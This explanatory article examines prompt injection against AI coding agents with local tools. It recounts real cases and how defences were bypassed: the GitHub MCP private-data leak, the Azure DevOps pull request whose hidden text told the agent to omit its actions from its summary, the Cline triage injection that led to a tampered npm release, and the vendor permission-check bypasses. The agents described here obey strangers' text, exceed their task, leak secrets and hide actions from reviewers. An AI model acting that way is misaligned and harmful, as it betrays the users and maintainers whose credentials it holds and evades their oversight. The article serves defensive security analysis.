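# How injected instructions reach AI agents with local tools: carriers, victim actions and severity scores

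## How a stranger's text becomes an agent's action

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker supplies text worded so that the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the software's developer or user. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the program. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves it in something the model will read when somebody else uses the program, such as a web page, an email or a bug report. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) traces the discovery to 2022. McHugh's team at Preamble found the weakness early and called it "command injection", and the software developer Simon Willison independently introduced the name "prompt injection", which became standard.

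An injection can spoil a chatbot's answer, but it can also do damage on the machine if the program runs commands and edits files.

### What an agent can reach

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a shell (which runs typed commands), a file editor or a web fetcher. The model produces only text, including requests to run a tool with certain inputs. Ordinary software around the model carries out each request and adds the result to what the model reads next. This repeats until the task is finished.

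An agent has local tool access when its tools act on the machine where it runs, with the rights of the account that started it. That machine may be a developer's own computer or a build server, which compiles and tests a project's code automatically. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

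Many agents get some of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent. Under the MCP specification, the server supplies a list of its tools, each with a name and usually a plain-language description, and the model decides when to call one. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes the path of a call. The user's request goes to the model, which writes a structured request. A client library translates that into a protocol message, the server matches the message to a tool, and the result returns along the same path.

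Local MCP servers typically run on the user's own computer, according to Google Cloud's *MCP server overview*, and Red Hat warns that they may execute any code there.

The specification says that a person "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a tool call, which in a technical standard is a recommendation rather than a requirement ("MUST"). In practice, according to the NSA guidance, some implementations have no way to codify such approvals, and servers can change what they do after the user has approved them, often without asking for approval again.

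According to a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, users also routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk belongs to the session as a whole and not to any single server. The post adds that an agent with an unrestricted shell is one injected instruction away from leaking data, whether the shell came through MCP or was built into the agent.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

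A model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write this context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions; u is the user's message; and d is material added during the task, such as documents, web pages and tool outputs. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work on. An indirect injection is attacker's text inside d that the model treats as an instruction with authority. Damianakis and Psounis also summarise how vendors' own documents rank these channels. Tool outputs, web pages and MCP tool descriptions rank lowest, with no authority.

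The model is meant to apply that ranking. Labels in the stream mark where each part begins and ends, but nothing forces the model to follow them.

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which developers have largely solved. In an SQL injection, a visitor to a website types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command before the visitor's input goes in, so the database can never interpret the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why the same fix does not work for language models. SQL's grammar lets a parser separate code from data, but natural language has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C writes that models don't make this separation internally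 either, because they only ever predict the "next token", and concludes that prompt injection may never be completely prevented.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfectly preventing prompt injection is mathematically impossible in models whose architecture does not enforce a separation between instructions and data. These models convert each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the embeddings of instructions and data share the same space. The theorem does not give the odds that any particular attack will succeed.

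Developers try to set outside text apart from instructions by putting delimiters around it, labeling it as tool output, or adding a warning. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering practices that fall short of a hard security boundary.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined models' internal activity to find out why role labels fail. They took identical passages of web text, wrapped each one in different role labels (user, tool output, the model's own reasoning and so on), and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only what the label contributed. They then gave one model a harmless conversation about gardening, all labelled as user text.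 The classifier still scored passages written in the style of the model's reasoning as 85 percent reasoning and 2 percent user text, which means that style had overridden the label.

The same confusion predicts whether attacks work. Ye and colleagues found that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70 percent where it measured the most. So a sentence on a web page can steer an agent partly because it sounds like something a user would write.

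Models often resist injected instructions. In another of their tests, an agent with a shell summarised a web page containing an ordinary injection, and the attack succeeded at most 2 percent of the time on every model but one, where it reached 26 percent. Newer models have also scored well. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by The Decoder, no attacks on Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and the attack success rate was 2.0 percent after fifteen attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. But in August 2026 Willison (2026) drew attention to an attack on the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger said the attack worked 80 percent of the time despite a protective mode that Anthropic had made the default. These results are compatible because a benchmark score covers only the attacks in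 the benchmark, and a good researcher looks for others.

### The four stages

In an invented example, a volunteer maintains a small open-source program that converts recipes from cups to grams. A stranger files an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request that anyone can post to a public project. The stranger correctly reports that the program converts honey incorrectly, then ends with a line asking any AI agent that reads the issue to create an empty file called "marmalade" in the maintainer's home folder.

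1. The stranger plants the text. Posting the issue takes a free account and no access to the maintainer's computer.
2. The text reaches the model. The maintainer asks an agent to summarise the week's new issues, and a tool fetches them, honey and marmalade together.
3. The model follows the text. It takes the last line as part of the job, though the maintainer asked only for a summary.
4. A tool call does the harm. The agent's file editor creates the file, with the maintainer's own rights.

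In this example, the harm is an empty file. A different tool call with the same permissions could read a password or change the program's code, and the first three stages would be much the same.

An attack fails if any stage fails. At stage two, software can remove hidden text before the model sees it. At stage three, the model may ignore the line. At stage four, the program can ask the maintainer before it writes a file, or the agent may have no tool that writes files. Only stage three depends on the model's judgement, and some attacks don't need the model even there, because the agent's program itself reads and applies certain settings files in a repository (a project's folder of code and its history).

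### Who can write to it, and what the victim must do

The carrier is whatever brings the injected text to the agent. In the example it is the issue, but it could also be a file, a web page or a tool description. How exposed a carrier leaves people depends largely on who can write to it and what the victim must do before the attack works.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) compares GitHub READMEs with issues and comments to show how much it matters who writes the text. A project's maintainers write its README, the introductory file on its front page, and visitors' agents read it. An attack there normally needs a maintainer willing to attack the project's own users. But anyone with an account can write issues and comments, which the maintainers' own agents read.

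Nakibly and Babo's count fits that reasoning. They found 43 attacks in hidden text across 142.7 million issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments, or about one per 3.3 million items. Of the 43, 39 were in issues. They also found attacks in four READMEs from two million popular repositories. The census leaves out injections in plain view, so the true totals are higher by an unknown amount. They also replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them, and removing the hidden comments stopped them all.

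As for the victim, the possible actions fall into five kinds.

- None. An event starts the agent, and nobody asks for the run or watches it. If the recipe project ran an unattended agent that sorted each new issue on arrival, the stranger's post would itself set the agent going.
- A routine request. The victim asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of issues or an explanation of a web page, and the agent meets the planted text while doing it.
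- Opening a repository. The victim opens a project's folder with the agent or in a code editor, and files inside it take effect without any further request.
- Accepting a prompt. The victim says yes to a question on the screen. A trust prompt asks, when a folder is first opened, whether the user trusts its contents; an approval prompt asks whether the agent may make one particular tool call.
- Installing a tool server. The victim adds an MCP server to the agent, and from then on the server's tool descriptions can reach the model.

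An attack may need more than one of these actions, such as opening a repository and then accepting a trust prompt. Some actions also give more warning than others. A developer who installs a stranger's program has at least made a decision about that stranger, but asking for a summary of bug reports gives the developer no particular reason to think about security.

### Carrier, concealment and flaw

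These attacks can differ in their carrier (where the text sits), their concealment (whether a person could have seen it) and their flaw (what the agent was wrongly able to do). Each can change while the others stay the same, but accounts of these attacks often conflate them.

McHugh separates the first two with the example of a résumé that contains white text on a white page. The résumé is the carrier, because it looks like an ordinary document and gives the software a reason to read it. The white text is the concealment. On GitHub, concealment often means an HTML comment, which the page never displays but an agent receives when it reads the raw version. Invisible Unicode characters can also spell out a whole message. The marmalade line was not concealed, so a maintainer who scrolled to the bottom of the issue would have seen it.

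The flaw lies in the agent or the software around it. It may be a missing approval prompt, a command that a safety check wrongly allows, or access to files that the task doesn't require. McHugh uses the term "capability abuse" for attacks that steer an agent into using permissions it already holds. Security engineers have long called the general pattern a "confused deputy", in which a program with high privileges acts on behalf of someone who has few. One way to spot the flaw is to apply a rule that David C recommends, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The stranger who wrote about honey had no right to create files on the maintainer's computer, so by this rule an agent reading the stranger's issue should not have had that right either.

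A CVE is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability in one product. For example, the NSA guidance cites CVE-2025-49596, a vulnerability in MCP Inspector, which is a program for testing MCP servers. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, based partly on whether anyone besides the attacker has to act for the attack to work.

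## A GitHub issue the owner asks the agent to read: the GitHub MCP server

In May 2025 the Zurich security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack much like the invented one on the recipe converter, except that this agent leaked private data. The agent got its tools from GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent read issues and code and open pull requests. The server is an open-source program separate from the GitHub site, according to heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. It works through the user's account, so the agent can also reach the user's private repositories.

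### From the issue to the leak

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. The researchers connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop app and used Claude 4 Opus, then a very new model.

The attacker first filed an issue on the Pacman repository, which anyone with a GitHub account could do. The issue looked like a friendly suggestion that the repository's author deserved more recognition, and it asked for the README to say more about the author and their other projects. The text was plainly visible on the issue's page.

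Nothing happened until the owner asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent fetched them through the server and followed the suggestion in one of them. The author's other projects included the private ones, so the agent read those too. It then put what it had found in a pull request on the Pacman repository, including the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary. Anyone can read a pull request on a public repository, so the information leaked without the owner having to merge anything.

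Invariant Labs describes the injection as relatively simple, and reports that many off-the-shelf detectors fail to catch it.

### What the owner did

The attack required the owner to do three things: connect the agent to an account with access to private repositories, make a harmless request about a public repository, and allow the tool calls, either by confirming each one or by having already chosen "Always Allow". The owner could have connected the account and chosen "Always Allow" long before the issue existed.

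Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, so an attentive owner had a fair chance of stopping the leak. The task concerned a public repository, so a request to read a private one would have looked out of place, and the owner had not asked for a pull request. But the owner would have had to read each prompt closely, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that this becomes a burden for people who use agents heavily and that "confirmation fatigue" sets in.

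If the owner has chosen "Always Allow", no prompt appears that would let them refuse the attack. The owner gives this blanket approval once, probably while doing something harmless. After that, the attacker doesn't need the owner to miss a warning, only to make a routine request. Invariant Labs says many users choose the setting but gives no figure, so it is hard to judge how often the attack would work in practice.

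Even a user who never chooses "Always Allow" may not be asked to approve every call. The Stack reports on tests that Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, ran on Copilot Chat, GitHub's assistant for the code editor VS Code. This agent also read issues through the GitHub MCP server. VS Code asked for confirmation before running tools it treated as sensitive but ran others without asking, and Stepankin found that planted text could make the agent use one of these to send a login token to an outside website. Such attacks could also open sensitive files or run code on the developer's machine. VS Code now asks before an agent reads or writes files outside the project's folder. Stepankin still wanted people to watch what the model does, because even the most resistant model in the tests, Claude Sonnet 4, could be reliably fooled.

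### Why the researchers called it architectural

Invariant Labs calls its finding a critical vulnerability affecting GitHub's server, but says in the same post that the server's code has no flaw. The server worked as intended. It returned the issues, then returned private files the owner was allowed to read, then opened a pull request the owner was allowed to open. Each call was legitimate on its own, but the model made them in a harmful order because of text it had read. The server cannot reliably distinguish calls that serve the owner's request from calls that serve a stranger's.

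For this reason, Invariant Labs argues that GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching the server, and that it should be fixed in the system that runs the agent. Any agent that uses the server is exposed, not just Claude Desktop.

The company calls this pattern a "toxic agent flow", an indirect prompt injection that triggers a harmful sequence of tool calls, which can happen even when all the tools are trustworthy. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the conditions for such a leak a "lethal trifecta": the agent has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and can send information out. Willison had worried that people would create these conditions by combining several MCP servers, but GitHub's server met all three on its own.

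Invariant Labs (2025), by July the research division of the security company Snyk, turned the idea into toxic flow analysis, a method for finding dangerous setups before anyone attacks them. Such setups are hard to find because an agent may use any combination of its tools, and *n* tools have 2ⁿ combinations. GitHub (2025) lists 27 tools in just two of its server's groups, which makes about 134 million combinations. The method therefore maps the possible sequences of tool calls. It labels the tools by how far their data can be trusted, how sensitive that data is and whether the tool could leak it, then scores the sequences that would break security. A high score means that the setup would allow a leak, but it doesn't measure whether a particular model would follow instructions injected in a particular text.

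### Would a narrower token have prevented it?

The server identifies itself to GitHub with an access token, which determines what the server may do. flyingpenguin's *RBAC in a Bunny Costume*, a scathing blog post, argues that the supposed vulnerability is just a badly chosen token. (RBAC is role-based access control, a long-established way of limiting what each user may do.) For years, GitHub has offered fine-grained tokens, which users can restrict to particular repositories. The post also objects that the attack works only if the victim switches off the security prompts or clicks through them unread, and accuses Invariant Labs of exaggerating a configuration mistake to sell monitoring tools.

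The blog is right about the token, at least for this demonstration. If the owner had restricted the token to the Pacman repository, GitHub would have denied access to the private files even if the model had followed every instruction in the issue. Invariant Labs itself recommends limiting an agent to the repositories it needs. The complaint about salesmanship also has some basis, since the company's post promotes its own products, which DevClass says are not a complete fix either.

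But some jobs need more than one repository. A developer may want an agent to fix a public library and then update the private product that depends on it. A token for that job must cover both, so anyone who can file an issue on the library could again reach the private product. Invariant Labs proposes letting the agent use any repository the token covers, but only one per session. The owner then wouldn't have to make a new token for each project, but the restriction would block the library job.

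A narrow token also doesn't stop the model from obeying the stranger's instructions, but it limits the damage to whatever the token allows in the public repository, which may include changing files there. It protects only people who take the trouble to create one. According to heise, the attack assumes some recklessness, but of a kind that is "probably not too far-fetched".

Since January 2026, the server has hidden any tools that an older "classic" token's permissions do not cover, which GitHub (2026) says reduces clutter and prevents errors. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool and GitHub checks permissions when the agent makes a call. Hiding tools would not have prevented the leak, because the token in the demonstration permitted every call the agent made.

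### What GitHub changed

In August 2025 GitHub added secret scanning to the remote version of the server, which it hosts. The server now scans what an agent sends in tool calls involving public repositories. If it detects a secret, such as a password or an access token, it blocks the call, though the user can usually override the block. The announcement covers only the remote version, not copies of the server that people run on their own machines.

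GitHub warns that the scan won't stop leaks of other kinds of data, leaks through channels it doesn't check, or anything a model does outside its tool calls. Invariant Labs' pull request contained a salary and a plan to move abroad, which are private but aren't credentials, so the scan would have let it through.

In December 2025 GitHub made two further changes. The server now removes hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, which would not have helped here because the issue's text was visible. GitHub also added Lockdown mode, which would have helped. When a user turns it on, the server returns content from a public repository only if its author has push access, the right to change the repository's code directly. The server returns an error if the agent tries to read an issue by anyone else, and it leaves their comments out of the results.

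Lockdown mode is optional, and its major drawback is that it filters out bug reports from strangers, which are a large part of why maintainers read issues. Someone proposed a similar filter for the server around the time of the disclosure, and DevClass called it "interesting but crude" because it would discard many useful contributions.

Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports an August 2026 test of lockdown mode on GitHub's own repository for the server, which the tester did not help maintain. The mode blocked a stranger's issue, as intended. It also blocked an issue by someone who should have had push access, apparently because the server could not look up that person's permissions with the tester's token. Classmethod concluded that the mode suits people protecting their own repositories but is of little use for reading other people's.

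Invariant Labs' finding does not appear to have received a CVE. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* lists one advisory for the server, from 2026, about a bug in Lockdown mode, the defence against this attack. When several people shared a server, it ran the lockdown checks for all of them with the first user's credentials. The 2025 attack involved no ordinary programming error of this kind, which probably explains why it has no entry. Anyone who follows the server's risks through that list will therefore miss the attack.

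### The pull request version: Azure DevOps

On July 21, 2026, Manifold Security published a similar attack on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and for building and releasing software. *Invisible Ink* (2026), an account from another security company, Secure.com, describes how Manifold's researcher Francisco Rosales hid instructions in an HTML comment in a pull request's description. Microsoft's official MCP server lets an agent read pull requests, run release pipelines and open wiki pages, all with the credentials of whoever is running the agent.

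The victim asked an agent to review the pull request. According to *Invisible Ink*, the agent followed every instruction. It approved the pull request, started a release pipeline in a project where the attacker had no rights, read a confidential wiki page and posted the contents in a comment the attacker could see. The hidden text also included an instruction to leave these actions out of the agent's summary so the reviewer would not notice them. The attack worked on Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, likewise describes agents reaching sensitive data "using a developer's permissions".

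Fewer people could carry out this attack than the one on GitHub, because the attacker had to be a contributor with access to one of the organisation's projects. But the attacker could gain more, because reviewers tend to be more senior and often have access to many projects.

Secure.com's first recommendation is to limit the agent's token to the project under review. That would have blocked the pipeline in the other project, but not necessarily the approval, because the approval took place inside the project under review and approving pull requests is part of a reviewer's job. Secure.com also recommends removing a review agent's tools for running pipelines, reading wikis and posting comments, but it does not mention approvals. A team that wants to be sure a person has approved each change would have to withhold the approval tool as well.

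Microsoft had already built a partial defence called spotlighting, which puts delimiters around outside text. It had applied spotlighting to the tools that return pipeline output and wiki pages, but not to the one that returns pull request descriptions. Manifold reported the problem to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which acknowledged and triaged it. As of July 22, 2026, Microsoft had not released a fix and the problem had no CVE.

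In Manifold's test a person still had to ask for the review, but Secure.com warns that teams are moving towards unattended review bots.

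## A GitHub issue that starts the agent by itself: Cline

The maintainers of Cline, itself an open-source coding agent, had already given a similar job to an unattended agent in December 2025. Developers install Cline as an extension to VS Code and similar editors, or as a command-line program from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On December 21, the maintainers added an agent to triage the project's issues by reading each new one, analysing it and writing a first response.

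The agent ran in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. Projects use files called workflows to list jobs and the events that start them, and GitHub runs the jobs on a temporary machine. Cline's triage workflow started Claude Code whenever anyone opened an issue and let the agent run shell commands, write files and fetch web pages. Any stranger could therefore start the agent and give it text of their choosing.

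### From an issue title to the publishing credentials

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness later that month. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) explains that the workflow pasted each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt. The model therefore received a stranger's words in the same message as the maintainers' instructions, rather than as tool output, which vendors rank lowest in authority.

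An attacker could get the agent to install a software package by writing an issue title that presented this as a required step before starting work. Installing a package can run a script that comes with it, so the attacker's code would run without the model processing it. Khan tried this on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own API key, and the agent installed the package every time.

An attacker who got this far would have found little on the temporary machine. The workflow's GitHub token could read the code and edit issues but not change the code, and the only other secret directly within reach was the Anthropic API key. Cline had more or less followed the GitHub MCP case's advice to limit token permissions.

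An attacker could get around the token's limits through a shared cache. Workflows save downloaded dependencies for later runs to reuse, and a workflow on a project's main branch can write to the same cache that other workflows there read. A second Cline workflow, which published a test version of the product every night, loaded its dependencies from this cache. Someone who controlled the triage machine could leave tampered files in the cache and wait for the nightly job, which held the publishing credentials, to load them.

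Those credentials were meant only for test versions, but they could also publish production releases. The two marketplaces that carry Cline's editor extension tie a credential to the publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline used the same npm package for test and production versions. According to Khan, one GitHub issue was enough to start a chain of steps that would let an attacker send an update to millions of developers.

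### The unanswered report and the tampered release

Khan reported all this to Cline on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote again on January 8, messaged the chief executive on January 18 and sent a last email on February 7, for which he received a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9. Cline reports in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that it removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

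The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone claiming to hold working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the two extension marketplaces. He passed this on to Cline, which replied on February 11 that it had replaced every publishing credential and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases.

But Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. The staff had checked their work on a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, somebody used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The main program file was identical to the previous release. The only addition was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that Cline's users had not asked for. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version and revoked the exposed token.

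According to Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, Cline had already set up "trusted publishing", in which npm accepts short-lived credentials from a known build platform. As far as Endor Labs could tell from the package's metadata, the maintainers had not switched off the older method, so a stolen long-lived token still worked. Cline has since switched off the older method, removed the triage agents, stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and begun testing whether revoked credentials still work.

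### How was the token stolen?

Cline confirms that the triage workflow was open to prompt injection from December 21 to February 9, that the npm token was exposed and that an outsider used it. It does not show how the outsider got the token. The post-mortem lists the steps an attacker "could" take but includes no log of anyone taking them. Khan also hedges, writing that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw.

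The circumstantial evidence is strong. Khan had been watching Cline's public build records, and between January 31 and February 3 he saw the nightly release job fail in an unusual way. The failures matched the traces left by Cacheract, a cache-tampering tool he had published, so he concluded that somebody had tampered with Cline's cache. He could not tell whether they had got in through the triage agent, but he called it the most obvious path.

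In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) then identified a likely entry point, a deleted issue recovered from an archive of GitHub activity. An account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation had opened the issue on January 28 (UTC). The issue's title contained an injection closely resembling ones that Khan had tested in his test copy of the repository, which was public at the time. Whoever ran the account had probably been watching Khan's work. The attacker cannot have got the idea from Khan's article, which came out twelve days after the issue was opened.

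Bargury states with "HIGH confidence" that this account stole the credentials and published the tampered package. The evidence for the theft is stronger than the evidence for the publication. The archive shows an attempted injection, and the odd failures in the nightly job began three days later, but nothing in the archive ties the account to the npm upload on February 17. The anonymous email adds a little support. Its sender correctly claimed to have a working npm token when Cline believed none was left, although Cline's account contradicts the sender's claim about OpenVSX. The connection is very probably real but is still an inference, although Willison (2026), in *Clinejection*, treats it as settled.

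The attacker's purpose is also uncertain. Bargury thinks the account belonged to a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward, because it had probed a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic the day before and the added package was harmless. His guess is reasonable, but the attacker still hasn't been identified.

### The maintainers and the people who installed the update

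The attack had two groups of victims, and they did different things.

On January 28, the stranger's issue started the agent without any action by Cline's maintainers, who had chosen a risky configuration in December and left a warning unread through January. They had little chance to intervene because, according to Bargury, the attacker closed the issue about five minutes after opening it and changed the title to "user error".

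The second group were developers who installed or updated Cline's command-line program on February 17. They only had to install it under its usual name from its usual source. No model read planted text on their machines either. By then the attack was an ordinary tampered package, and it would have worked just as well on someone who had never used an AI agent. The only figure for how many people were affected comes from a news aggregator. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* gives roughly 4,000 downloads, which is not a count of people, and some of the downloads may have been automatic.

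The attack could have done much more harm, because the script could have installed anything the user's account had permission to install. If the attacker had published a tampered editor extension instead, developers with automatic updates would have received it without doing anything. Cline says nobody tampered with its editor extensions.

### The settings that removed the victim's action

Claude Code Action is Anthropic's component for running Claude Code in GitHub Actions. By default, it runs only for users with write access to the repository, but Cline had removed that restriction by setting "allowed_non_write_users" to allow everyone.

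RyotaK (2026) points out in *Poisoning Claude Code* that Anthropic's documentation labelled the setting "RISKY" and advised using it only in workflows with very limited permissions. Yet Anthropic's own example of an issue-triage workflow used it, and many projects copied the example. According to a comment in the example, triage needed the setting if outsiders were to open issues. The comment is correct, since an agent that sorts strangers' bug reports as they arrive has to read text from strangers, and this makes the choice hard to dismiss as carelessness.

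Running the agent in a build pipeline also removes a second safeguard, the approval prompt. Nobody is at the build server to answer it, so whoever sets up the agent must approve its tools in advance. In the GitHub MCP demonstration, the owner could have declined to choose "Always Allow". A build pipeline can't work without something close to that setting, so the important choice is which tools to allow. Cline allowed a shell, which triage hardly needs. In its post-mortem, Cline compares this to giving every GitHub user a shell.

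A workflow with limited permissions can still be useful to an attacker. RyotaK notes that permission to write issues also allows editing other people's issues, and that the workflow must always hold an API key. Until Anthropic changed the default, each run also posted a public summary of the agent's actions, which could leak a secret.

The default setting was not completely safe either. RyotaK found that the check for write access let through any GitHub App, an automated account that anybody can create. An outsider could use one to start an agent meant to respond only to trusted people, and Anthropic's own repositories were exposed. Anthropic fixed this in January 2026, four days after the report. It later made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the run was triggered, because an attacker could otherwise slip instructions into a trusted person's text. RyotaK, who has reported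 around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, still advises against opening the agent to all users.

Microsoft (2026) found another gap in the same component. Anthropic had blocked shell commands from accessing the workflow's secrets, but the agent's file-reading tool could still read the API key. Anthropic closed the gap within a week of the report. Microsoft had started looking because its researchers saw people trying such injections against several vendors' agents in public repositories. In one attempt, an issue disguised as a feature request got an agent to open a pull request that would have put malicious code on a documentation site. Microsoft believes the attacker was practising on a copy of the real project.

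Microsoft recommends that maintainers follow the "Agents Rule of Two", which allows a workflow any two parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" but never all three, and treats the power to change things like the power to send information out. The rule is harder to apply than it looks, since the most valuable secrets in Cline's case, the publishing credentials, belonged to a different workflow that shared a cache with the triage job. A maintainer who checked only the triage job would have found an API key and missed those credentials.

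### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that agents from three large vendors had the same weakness as Cline. Guan called the attack "Comment and Control", a pun on the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct hacked machines, because GitHub carried both the instructions to the agent and the stolen secrets back. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account.

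The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that inspects pull requests for security problems. The researchers put the injection in a pull request's title, and the agent published the repository's credentials as if they were a finding. Against Google's Gemini CLI Action, they used an issue title and comments, and the agent posted its API key publicly. Neither attack required a maintainer to do anything. The first works only where a project has chosen to share secrets with workflows started by an outsider's pull request, because GitHub normally withholds them.

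GitHub's Copilot agent was the exception. It starts when someone assigns it an issue, so the attack needed a maintainer to take that routine step. Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment, so the maintainer saw a harmless-looking issue. GitHub had given this agent three further protections. It filtered secrets out of the agent's shell, scanned the agent's changes for credentials and restricted which websites the agent could contact. Guan got past all three. The website restriction didn't stop the attack because the agent needs access to GitHub, which the attacker was also using.

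The vendors' replies differed more than the flaws did:

| Agent | What started it | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | A pull request | Anthropic blocked one command, added warnings to its documentation and paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | An issue or comment | Google added defensive instructions to the system prompt and paid $1,337 |
| Copilot agent | A maintainer assigning the issue | GitHub first closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it, called the problem an architectural limitation and paid $500 |

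Anthropic told Guan that its action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which leaves whoever installs the security reviewer to work out what it can safely review. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's action should still work in principle with different wording, although he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). Google's new instructions left the Gemini agent with the same tools as before. Guan recommends allowing only the few tools a job needs, because another command can usually do what a banned one did.

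### GitLost

In July 2026 Sasi Levi of Noma Security disclosed a leak involving GitHub Agentic Workflows, a new product that lets teams describe an automated job in plain language and have an agent carry it out. The leak closely resembles the one Invariant Labs had demonstrated a year earlier, except that it doesn't require a request from the owner.

In *GitLost*, Levi describes a workflow in which an agent read an issue when it was assigned and replied with a comment. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers posted an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README of a private repository and posted the contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but after repeated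 attempts Levi found a wording that bypassed them.

In a team where a person assigns issues by hand, the attack would have required that person to act, much as with Copilot. Levi reports that the attack also worked with other triggers. The damage came from the setting that allowed access to private repositories, which a workflow that answers public issues rarely needs.

### The vendors' own repositories

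To rule out customer error as the main cause of these problems, Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's agents in the vendors' own repositories, with default configurations. Meged presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors have patched all of the flaws.

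*Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, Arent's detailed notes on the talk, describes three rounds of attack and response involving Claude Code. Anthropic had put 23 checks on the shell commands that its GitHub agent could run without approval. Meged found a permitted command with an option that passed the checks but started another program. Anthropic responded by restricting the agent's shell access. Meged then used a supposedly read-only command to read files outside the project. Anthropic first said this was outside its threat model, but later closed the channel through which the files' contents leaked.

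The third round became CVE-2026-54316. Claude Code could fetch pages from about 98 approved sites without asking, so that it could look up documentation. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models and each model has a public download count. An injected agent could leak a secret by choosing which of the attacker's files to fetch, and the attacker could then work out the secret from the download counts. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) adds that these fetches bypassed even an operator's own tool restrictions. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), version 2.1.163 fixed the flaw, and a June assessment recorded no exploitation.

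Google used Gemini CLI to triage every new issue in Gemini CLI's own repository, with all tool calls approved automatically. Google had already patched the repository once, after Daelman's *PromptPwnd* reported the general pattern there and at at least five Fortune 500 companies. Meged found that the secrets Google had removed from the agent's process could still be read from its parent process, and that the list of permitted commands did not really limit what ran. As a result, an issue from a stranger could lead to control of the repository.

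Gemini CLI could also be attacked without persuading the model. As Aikido explains, the program automatically trusted whatever folder it ran in when no person was present, and loaded settings from it. A person at the computer would have seen a trust prompt. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) describes how a malicious settings file could run code on the build machine before the agent's sandbox, the enclosure meant to contain it, had started. The fix removes the automatic trust, and Google warned in its advisory, OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), that the change might break existing workflows.

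OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues in the Codex repository was more carefully designed. One agent read the stranger's issue and classified it. Ordinary code then checked the classification before a second agent, which held a GitHub token, applied the label. But both agents worked in the same folder. Meged got the first agent to write a rules file there, and the second read it as standing instructions. The check passed because the classification itself was fine. OpenAI has since separated the two jobs, made the sandbox read-only and protected the rules file.

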